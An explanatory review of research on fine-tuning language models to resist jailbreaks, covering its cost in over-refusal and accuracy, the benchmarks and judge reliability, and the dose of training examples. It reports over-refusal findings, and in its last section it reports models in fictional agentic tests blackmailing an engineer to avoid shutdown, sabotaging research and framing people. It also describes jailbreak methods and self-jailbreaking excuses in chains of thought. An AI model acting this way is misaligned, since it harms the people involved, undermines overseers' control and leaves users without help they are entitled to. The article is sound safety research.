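# Moral supervised fine-tuning against jailbreaks: how much it protects, and what it costs in over-refusal and accuracy

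## What is moral supervised fine-tuning, and how are its benefit and cost measured?

Moral supervised fine-tuning is a way of making a language model harder to misuse. Developers train the model further on a few hundred or a few thousand example answers that decline harmful requests, give ethical reasons or make moral choices. They want the model to keep declining even when someone words a harmful request to get around its earlier training. The term is a descriptive label for a family of experiments that go by several names. Much of the method's appeal is that it is inexpensive, but a known side effect is that it can make a model refuse harmless requests.

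### How a chat model is made

A chat model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. It can then continue any text, but it may continue a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train the network on instructions and questions paired with suitable answers, and it starts to behave like an assistant. In preference training, people or another model compare answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) describes preference training as the standard way to make a model less willing to help with harm.

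Fine-tuning without the safety examples produces a helpful-only model, which follows malicious instructions about as readily as innocent ones. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that such a model becomes more dangerous as it gets better at following instructions.

Developers can apply moral supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at different stages of training. Bianchi and colleagues mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, so their models learned to answer and to refuse in the same round of training. Gupta and colleagues started from chat models that had already been trained to refuse. Models that already refuse most jailbreaks have less room to improve. One of the models they started from, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave harmful answers to only 11.5% of the jailbreaks in a standard test before any further training.

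A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model give help it would refuse if asked directly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight techniques, including invented fictional scenarios, persuasion, translation into languages with little training data, and strings of characters found by computer search. Ordinary users also come up with jailbreaks. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere searched logs of real chatbot conversations and found about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, which they grouped into some 5,700 distinct kinds. The average jailbreak in those logs combined six tactics.

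### What the training does

SFT needs pairs: a prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ that the model should give. The answer is a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. At each position the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for one pair is the negative sum of the log probabilities of the target tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

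A probability close to 1 has a logarithm close to 0, so the loss is small when the model was already likely to write the target answer and large when it was likely to write something else. The training software calculates how the loss changes with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next examples.

In an invented example, the prompt is "My neighbour is away. How do I get into his house?" and the target answer is "I won't help." The answer is treated as four tokens: "I", "won't", "help" and the full stop. If the model initially gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.80, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.008, and the loss (using natural logarithms) is about 4.8. After some training, the token probabilities might be 0.70, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, which gives a product of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.0.

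Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. If the model first gave "Sure" a probability of 0.60 as the opening word, that probability can be at most 0.30 once "I" has risen to 0.70. Training pushes up each target token's score in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. At the start of training, that value is 0.9 for "won't" and only 0.2 for the full stop. Training therefore raises scores most where the refusal departs from what the model would otherwise have written.

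The formula has no term for harm, so the loss on this example falls just as far whether the model learns to refuse help with break-ins or to refuse every question containing the word "house". The model can learn the difference only from other examples in the mix, such as a question about painting a house paired with a helpful answer. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) attribute much needless refusal to this kind of shortcut, which they call lexical overfitting, where the model reacts to certain words more than to the request. Bianchi and colleagues give the example "How can I kill weeds?", a harmless question that contains the word "kill".

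Experiments with small training sets often leave most of the model unchanged. Bianchi and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It uses the same loss as full fine-tuning but takes less compute.

### Four kinds of target answer

Since the formula works for any text, experiments can differ widely in what they ask the model to say.

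The simplest target is a bare refusal, like the one above. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 such pairs, with answers like "That's a request I'm not equipped to handle." They varied the wording to keep the models from becoming rigid, but noted that this made jailbreaks slightly more likely to work.

A refusal can also give an ethical reason. In the example of the neighbour's house, the model might say, "I won't help with that. It is his home, and going in without his consent would wrong him even if you took nothing." In practice, such refusals can be hard to tell apart from bare ones. The training data from *WildTeaming at Scale* pairs harmful prompts with detailed refusals written by GPT-3.5, and Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe answers to 2,000 hostile questions, most of which were refusals.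 A detailed refusal may cite the law or the risk to the person asking without giving a moral reason, so testing whether moral reasons help requires checking what the answers contain.

Other targets are answers revised to fit a constitution, meaning a written list of principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, and rewrites it to produce the target. Anthropic introduced this procedure in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. For example, the model might rewrite a draft that scolds the person with the absent neighbour so that it declines the harmful part but still offers an alternative: "I can't help you get in. If you left something there, he could ask someone with a key to fetch it."

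The remaining kind of target is a moral choice. The prompt describes a dilemma or a game with payoffs, and the target picks an option. If a cashier has handed back too much change, for example, the target might be "Tell the cashier." In a game, it might be the cooperative move. The examples need not include harmful requests or refusals, so if this training makes jailbreaks fail more often, learning to choose well must have carried over to refusing.

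Some data sets don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Gupta and colleagues, for example, sampled 64 answers to each jailbreak from the model being trained. When a jailbreak produced both harmful and harmless answers, they used one of the harmless ones as the training target. The targets are therefore in the model's own words and may or may not include a reason.

The names used in the literature do not follow these distinctions. Bianchi and colleagues use "safety-tuning", *WildTeaming at Scale* uses "safety training", and Gupta and colleagues use "safety fine-tuning". Nikolić and colleagues use "alignment", or "pseudo-alignment" because the models in their experiment refused harmless subjects. Two papers may use the same label for training on quite different answers.

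### Benefit and cost as fractions

The benefit is a fall in the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. The cost, which researchers call the alignment tax, has two parts here. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts the model refuses. Accuracy loss is the drop in the share of ordinary test questions it answers correctly. The counts below are invented.

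| Quantity | Fraction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | harmful prompts answered harmfully ÷ harmful prompts tested | 60/200 = 30% | 12/200 = 6% |
| Over-refusal | harmless prompts refused ÷ harmless prompts tested | 10/250 = 4% | 40/250 = 16% |
| Accuracy | questions answered correctly ÷ questions asked | 700/1,000 = 70% | 680/1,000 = 68% |

Papers report such changes either in percentage points or relative to the starting value. In the table, ASR falls by 24 points, or 80% in relative terms, and accuracy falls by 2 points, or 2.9% in relative terms. A paper that reports the drop in ASR in relative terms but the drop in accuracy in points makes the tradeoff look better than it is.

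None of the fractions means much alone. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, but Röttger and colleagues call such a model perfectly harmless and completely useless. They also distinguish full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway, or answers only part of the question. Llama 2, with the instructions that Meta originally shipped, fully refused 38% of their harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate was either 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

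A study that tests only plain harmless requests can miss most of a model's over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues report refusals separately for plain harmless requests and for jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, which have the long role-play style of a jailbreak but ask for nothing harmful. Before their training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.5% of the plain requests and between 20% and 22% of the jailbreak-shaped ones.

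Some influential work does not report an ASR. Bianchi and colleagues measured safety mainly with OpenAI's moderation service and a model trained on human ratings from 0 to 4 to score how harmful an answer is. Both give an average level of harm, which cannot be converted exactly into the share of attacks that succeed.

### What the standard test sets contain

Five public collections come up again and again in this field.

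HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring attack success rate (ASR). It lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. A hundred of the text behaviours involve reproducing copyrighted material, which is a different kind of failure from helping someone poison people. Studies often use only part of the collection. *WildTeaming at Scale*, for example, used 159 of the behaviours.

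StrongREJECT also concerns attacks, but it grades the quality of what the attacker gets. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, all with answers that a person could check. A language model then rates each answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

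$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero. For an answer rated 4 and 3, the ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.625. The average score over all prompts is a graded measure, and researchers must set a cut-off to turn the scores into an ASR.

WildJailbreak, the data set that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, has a training portion and a test portion. The training portion contains 262,000 pairs of four types: about 50,000 plain harmful requests, 50,000 plain harmless ones, 83,000 harmful jailbreaks and 79,000 jailbreak-shaped benign prompts. The test portion contains 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and 250 jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, so it can be used to measure both ASR and the over-refusal rate. The same process produced the training and test prompts, so a good test result for a model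 trained on WildJailbreak shows that the model can handle new examples of a familiar kind.

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless questions of ten types. Some use a word with a second, violent meaning; others ask about history, video games or the privacy of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts differ from the harmless ones by a few words but are unsafe, which makes it possible to detect a model that answers everything. OR-Bench also measures over-refusal, using a much larger set of machine-written prompts that sound harmful but are not.

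None of the five measures accuracy loss. For that, researchers turn to general examinations of knowledge, mathematics or reading.

### Why attack success rates from different papers do not compare

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model, the prompts, the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge, which is the program or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Changing any of these changes the ASR, sometimes by more than any training effect.

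The choice of judge can matter most in measuring whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and had three judges rate the results. The first judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The second is a classifier that other researchers trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model that follows the StrongREJECT instructions.

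| Attack | Stock phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Two of the three judges rank translation as the best of the eight attacks, and the third ranks it as the worst. They disagree partly because an answer can contain no refusal and still give no help. When the researchers read the final answers from one model, Vicuna, 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Souly and colleagues had found the same problem two years earlier, when they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translation into Scots Gaelic and got mostly empty or incoherent text. The trained classifier scores translation much higher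 than the StrongREJECT judge does, and fiction much lower, so a reader can't correct for a judge by treating it as uniformly strict or lenient.

Human ratings give some idea of which automated judges to trust. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared their ratings with those of automated judges on a scale from 0 to 1. The HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT judge were each off by about 0.01. Searching for stock phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, so older results that rely on this method deserve the most suspicion.

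Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the effect of judge error into a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected measurement is then

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

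In one example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true attack success rate of $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

The formula also applies to comparisons before and after training. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and fine-tuning cuts the true rate from 30% to 5%. The measured rate then falls from 34% to 14%, which slightly understates the improvement and makes the fine-tuned model look nearly three times as vulnerable as it is. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but moral SFT changes the answers the judge reads, so they may not. For example, a judge that searches for stock phrases like "I cannot" would count a refusal as a successful attack if it argued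 from the neighbour's right to his home without using any of those phrases. The same judge would recognise a bare refusal, so it could rank the two kinds of training in the wrong order.

Judges built on language models make fewer mistakes than judges that match text patterns, but they still make some. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of prompting models without training any, collected 8,559 answers to WildJailbreak prompts and sent 1,413 of them to human reviewers. Among the 1,378 audited cases with complete labels, the reviewers overrode the language-model judge in 359 (26.1%) and the pattern-matching judge in 65.7%. Typical problem cases were answers that refused and then helped anyway, and refusals of security work that the prompt had explicitly authorised.

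The figure of 26.1% comes from an audit that focused on hard cases, so it can't be taken as the judge's general error rate. The two automated judges had disagreed on 87% of the flagged cases. Over all the answers, the language-model judge matched the final label 95.8% of the time. That number is probably too high, because no person checked 7,146 of the answers, and their final label was simply the one the automated judges had agreed on. Reviewers did check 188 other cases in which both judges had given the same label, and they reversed 37 of them. These cases were unusual too, so the true error rate is uncertain, but it is probably above 4%. That is a large uncertainty for a paper that reports an ASR of 2% or 3% after fine-tuning.

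Papers also differ in how they combine results from different attacks. In the table above, the average success rate over eight attacks is 26.8% when judged by the StrongREJECT instructions, while the strongest attack, persuasion, reaches 52.7%. Against Vicuna alone, persuasion succeeded on every request. The average measures how often an attack chosen at random from the researchers' list would succeed. A real attacker can choose the method that works, so the strongest attack's rate is closer to what a deployed model faces. Even that rate is a lower bound for an attacker who can try several methods, since different attacks may succeed on different prompts.

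The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring attack had 392 answers to choose from for each prompt, while the other had one. With 392 attempts, a prompt that works only one time in a hundred will almost always work at least once. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by limiting each attack to at most five answers. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had led the fictional scenario by 32 points, but it trailed by 50 under the new limit. The change also simplified the rewriting attack's search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

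Mazeika and colleagues found that even changing how many tokens a model can generate could shift the ASR by up to 30% when the judge searches for stock phrases, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Evaluations also label some prompts harmful when they are not. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts on political activity from one large evaluation and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. The evaluation counts a model as unsafe for answering the last two, even though those answers are acceptable.

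The most useful comparison is therefore within a single study that tests the model before and after training with the same prompts, attacks, number of attempts and judge. Comparing an attack success rate of 3% in one paper with 10% in another provides very little evidence about which training set was better.

### The jailbreak tax

The alignment tax affects ordinary users, because the model refuses more of their requests or answers less accurately. The jailbreak tax, despite its similar name, is the loss of quality in answers an attacker gets by jailbreaking a model, compared with what the model could do without safeguards.

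Measuring it on real harmful requests is awkward, because few people can tell a good answer from a bad one and nobody should be testing them in the kitchen. Nikolić and colleagues used school mathematics instead. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematical questions, by SFT on bare refusals or by a standing instruction, then attacked the models with jailbreaks and checked the answers that came through. If BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model and JailUtil is the accuracy among answers that got past the refusal, then

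$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

If a model originally solved 90% of the problems and solves 45% under a jailbreak, the tax is one half. The worst attack in the study reduced accuracy by up to 92% of its original value. Other attacks left accuracy almost unchanged, which shows that refusal training hadn't destroyed the model's mathematical ability. The losses under the more damaging attacks therefore came from the jailbreaks, not from refusal training.

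This tax does little to make jailbreaks of strong models less worrying. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and found an average relative performance loss of 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. Nikolić and colleagues, however, found that the tax was no smaller for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters than for one with 8 billion.

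The tax also complicates the measurement of moral SFT. A judge that follows the StrongREJECT instructions gives the same low score to a refusal and to an answer that complies but is nonsense. If the score falls after fine-tuning, the model may be refusing more, or it may be answering the same attacks less competently. Reporting the refusal rate on harmful prompts alongside the score would show which.

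## How few examples are enough to lower jailbreak success?

The number of examples needed depends on what the model could already do and how hard the test is. Researchers have restored a chat model's refusals with a single example, but only against plain harmful requests. Against jailbreaks, training on 50 examples has greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR), though 14% to 25% of attacks still worked.

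### A few hundred examples against direct requests

Bianchi and colleagues ran the early experiment that made small safety sets look promising. They fine-tuned pretrained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the same 20,000 ordinary instructions, adding 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, and compared the results with a model fine-tuned without any safety examples.

The researchers read the first 50 answers to malicious instructions from the model trained without safety examples and judged 44 unsafe. Average harm scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the training mix. The paper's headline figure of 3% corresponds to about 600 examples. All three models followed a similar pattern.

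As the researchers added safety examples, refusals of safe prompts also rose. With 2,000 examples, more than half of the answers to 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest were needlessly cautious. The researchers suspected that the training mix had too few harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about jailbreaks. The harmful test prompts were short and direct, most averaging 9 to 20 words. Bianchi and colleagues write in their limitations that they tested direct questions rather than adversarial attacks, and that they expected expert attackers to get around the training.

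One of their own results pointed to the same weakness. They had reworded the questions in their safety data as instructions, so "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained on the original questions complied with malicious instructions more often. Rewording a question as an instruction is a far milder change than a jailbreak, yet it still weakened the protection.

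### Fifty examples in a reasoning model

Newer experiments use reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that training a chat model to reason about mathematics or code can undo its refusals. The original chat models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, and the reasoning models trained from them answered 60% to 95%. The chains of thought often contained invented excuses. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because nobody has disguised the request.

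To prevent it, they drew 50 examples at random from the 1,000 that Wang, Tu and colleagues describe in *STAR-1* (2026). Each example contains a harmful request, a chain of thought about a written usage policy, and an answer. Yong and Bach added the 50 examples to the 1,000 science and mathematics problems used to train the reasoning model s1.1-7B, then repeated its training from the original chat model. They did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Safety examples made up about 5% of the mix, close to the share that had worked for Bianchi and colleagues.

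| Test | Llama 8B: ASR without → with the 50 examples | s1.1-7B: ASR without → with the 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain StrongREJECT requests | 81.7% → 8.1% | 80.2% → 4.9% |
| Prefilling (the attacker supplies the start of the answer) | 93.8% → 14.4% | 92.1% → 14.6% |
| Adaptive attack | 87.2% → 16.7% | 85.4% → 14.3% |
| Past-tense rewording | 89.4% → 17.2% | 88.6% → 16.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 94.1% → 24.6% | 90.7% → 19.7% |

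These are large drops under a strict standard. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted any score above 1 as a successful attack, even if the answer gave only vague guidance. None of the 50 training examples used the attacks in the table. The model's scores on science and mathematics tests did not fall.

WildJailbreak remained the hardest test, and more data of the same kind barely helped. Yong and Bach report an attack success rate of 21.4% on it after training on all 1,000 examples, compared with 24.6% for the Llama model trained on 50. On plain StrongREJECT requests, the rates were 7.8% and 8.1%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training sets need to include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests.

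Training on the 50 examples made the model less likely to act on excuses for helping, but did not stop it from writing them. About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still came after a chain of thought that contained such an excuse.

### A thousand examples chosen from half a million

Yong and Bach drew their examples from a set that had already been heavily filtered. Wang and colleagues started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They used GPT-4o to sort these into eight categories of harm, such as privacy and self-harm, and wrote a policy for each category with rules on when to refuse and how to respond. They then had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, use the relevant policy to write a chain of thought and an answer for each instruction.

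GPT-4o graded the results from 0 to 10 on whether they were safe, whether they applied the relevant rules and no others, and whether the reasoning was sound. 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

They fine-tuned five smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful prompts, so higher numbers are better.

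| Model size (parameters) | Safe answers, average of four tests | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, average of five reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% → 90.3% | 53.2% → 84.8% | 44.2% → 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% → 93.3% | 50.0% → 87.6% | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% → 94.6% | 53.2% → 92.8% | 56.3% → 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% → 95.6% | 60.0% → 92.8% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
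| 32 billion | 68.4% → 96.1% | 58.4% → 93.6% | 74.8% → 76.1% |

Safety rose by an average of 40.0 percentage points, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points. On WildJailbreak alone, safety rose by 35.4 points. Larger models gained less because they were safer to begin with. Wang and colleagues saw signs of over-refusal on XSTest.

The 8-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 7.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts, while Yong and Bach report 21.4% after training on the same 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues judged the answers with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, while Yong and Bach used GPT-5 with their strict cut-off. The rates of unsafe answers before training also differed, at 46.8% in one paper and 94.1% in the other. The gap between 7.2% and 21.4% is therefore not evidence that either team trained its model better.

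Comparisons within the STAR-1 study are more informative, and they show that the content of the examples mattered much more than their number. Wang and colleagues trained the two smallest models on SafeChain, an earlier safety set of 40,000 examples with chains of thought. With 1,000 SafeChain examples, the models gave safe answers 66.1% and 67.1% of the time. Using all 40,000 raised these rates only to 71.3% and 70.6%. With 1,000 STAR-1 examples, the rates were 90.3% and 93.3%, but they fell to 76.0% and 83.9% when the researchers instead used 1,000 examples that GPT-4o had graded lower.

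A small set of examples seems to work best when its answers look like those the model already writes. Cutting the chains of thought from the examples, leaving only the final answers, reduced the safety of three reasoning models by an average of 18.5 points. Ordinary chat models, which answer without a chain of thought, did slightly better with the shortened examples.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) selected examples from a training set that did include jailbreaks, made up of 40,000 examples from the training portion of WildJailbreak. They fine-tuned two reasoning models, which started with ASRs of 19% and 38% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced these to 2% and 1%. Training on 700 selected examples reduced both to 6%, and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test by about one point, compared with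 two or more for the full set.

Three to six times as many attacks succeed after training on 700 examples as after training on the larger set, so Yin and colleagues are generous in calling the two results comparable. Still, the 700 examples removed most of the vulnerability. This fits the view that including jailbreaks in the training data helps a model resist jailbreaks in the test, although the training and test prompts came from the same collection, which makes the test easier than Yong and Bach's.

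### Why so little data can work

A model can usually identify harmful prompts already, so fifty examples don't need to teach it what is harmful across hundreds of topics, which they couldn't do. When Yong and Bach asked their reasoning models to label StrongREJECT prompts as safe or unsafe, the models got 95% to 99% right, yet they answered most of the same prompts when asked directly.

Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. At every token, a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers it uses to predict the next token. Yin and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from a hidden state whether the model would refuse. In poorly protected reasoning models, the probe's refusal score rose and stayed high during the chain of thought, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They selected their 700 examples by the size of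 this drop.

They traced it to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the ASR below 10% without any further training. The network therefore already had the information needed for a refusal, but other parts of it were suppressing the effect of that information. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a related result, that a linear classifier can still separate harmful from harmless cases well into an answer if it reads the hidden state at a newly inserted marker for the start of the assistant's turn.

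On this account, fine-tuning links refusal to knowledge the model already has. *DataRx* (2026), which studies safety lost during fine-tuning for other tasks, suggests the same idea may explain why small sets of examples work, but leaves the question to future research.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme case in *Safety at One Shot*. They started with chat models that refused most harmful requests and deliberately weakened their refusals by training them on 100 harmful answers. The models then answered between 95% and 99% of plain harmful requests. Next, the researchers trained each model for ten passes on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal.

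| Model | ASR before damage | After damage | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |

One example restored the models' earlier safety training but added little to it. Each model returned to roughly the level of safety its developers had left it at, or a little better. The models also stayed in the same order, with Mistral the least safe both before the damage and after the repair. The pretrained models that Bianchi and colleagues used had no safety training to restore, which may be why they needed hundreds of examples.

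To explain why a few examples can be enough, Zhang and colleagues looked at the gradient, the list of adjustments that an example would make to the model's weights. They compared the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient from 256 safety examples. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94 across four models, on a scale where 1 means that the main directions coincide. Most refusals change the weights in much the same direction, so after the first few, further examples are partly redundant.

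The choice of example still matters when there is only one. In a damaged Llama 2 model, training on a refusal about malware left an ASR of 16.4%, while two of the three general refusals tested each lowered it to zero. All these tests used plain requests, so they show how few examples a model needs to regain its refusals, but not whether the repaired model would withstand a jailbreak.

### Training changes mainly the start of the answer

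A model can also learn to refuse with little training because the first few words of an answer largely determine the rest. After "I won't help with", even a model without safety training is likely to continue with a refusal. Fine-tuning can therefore lower its loss by changing the first few tokens and leaving later ones almost unchanged. Researchers call the result shallow alignment.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, show how this follows from the training loss. A token that the model already expects produces little learning. Suppose that, after the first few tokens of a refusal, the untrained model gives every further token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. At the start of training, the predicted probabilities at those later positions then satisfy

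$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The left side measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the weights, and $C$ is an upper limit on how sensitive the model's raw scores are. If the model assigns 98% probability to each later token, $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the left side is at most $0.2C$. As that probability approaches 100%, the limit on the left side approaches zero.

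Real models tend toward the theorem's ideal case but are less certain. Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama models without safety training on 256 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, probabilities rose sharply after the opening tokens, but only to around 0.5. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the theorem's limit is $C$, which restricts nothing.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Thong Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a finished Llama 3.1 chat model with its pretrained base model using KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. On harmful prompts, the divergence was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 by the twentieth token, so safety training had changed the opening much more than what followed.

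They also counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the chat model does, and took them as a sign of unfinished learning. This measure is harder to interpret because any change to a model must make some tokens less likely, and the count was highest at the start, where training had changed the model most. They also compared a Llama 3.1 pretrained model with a Llama 3 chat model, so differences between the two releases may have affected the count.

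Their interventions are more persuasive. When Thong Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens favoured by the base model throughout the answer, the success rate of a short prefilling attack on Llama 3.1 fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most benchmark scores changed by less than two points. They then trained models with a similar penalty, using 330 harmful examples and a set of mathematics problems to preserve ability. The success rate of a longer version of the attack fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen 2.5. Ordinary safety training had evidently left much room for improvement on later tokens.

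These chat models had far more safety training than a few hundred examples provide. If that much training leaves later tokens nearly unchanged, a small set of short refusals probably does too, though the study did not test this. A model trained on such a set may refuse reliably when it writes its own opening words but comply when an attack writes them for it. Its low ASR on plain requests would greatly overstate its protection.

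The small reasoning sets may partly avoid this problem. If protection depended entirely on the opening words, prefilling should have been the most effective attack on Yong and Bach's retrained models, but it succeeded about 14% of the time, less often than past-tense rewording or WildJailbreak. One likely reason is that their training examples work through a policy before refusing, so the decision comes later and the model learns it from more of the text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) supports this explanation. Its models learn to write a safety assessment and a decision before they answer, and the change from training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

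### Where the studies agree and disagree on dose

In all these experiments, the first examples bring most of the benefit, but the studies differ on how many are enough. Zhang and colleagues recommend a single example, because adding more did little for safety and noticeably reduced performance on the model's main task. Yong and Bach found 50 nearly as good as 1,000. Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 for a substantial effect. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) introduces a set of 80,000 examples but also reports good results against jailbreaks with about 500. Experiments with Egida, another safety data set, used 2,000.

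Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. Restoring a model's lost refusals of plain harmful requests takes between one and 50 examples, while teaching them to a pretrained model takes several hundred. More data continues to help against varied jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues needed 700 examples from a set that included jailbreaks to lower the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak to 6%, and the full 40,000 to lower it to 1% or 2%. Training on jailbreaks can also cause over-refusal. When Gupta and colleagues trained on only the hardest ones, the ASR fell to between 1% and 3%, but the models refused 74% to 94% of benign prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

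## Do moral reasons in the training answers protect better than refusals alone?

Reasoning in the training answers probably helps, but it is unclear whether the reasoning has to be moral. Only one experiment described here compares the jailbreak resistance of models trained on the same harmful prompts with and without reasoning. In it, teaching a model to assess each request before refusing lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 8.0% to 1.9% for one model and from 4.1% to 0.5% for another. Anthropic reported that ethical reasons had a large effect, but on a different kind of misbehaviour.

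### Ethical reasons in agentic dilemmas

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. These tests are agentic, meaning that the model has tools such as email and acts on its own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would prevent this harm. Most of the comparisons below use Claude Sonnet 4 and three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three tests, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

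The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, and they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant had resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%.

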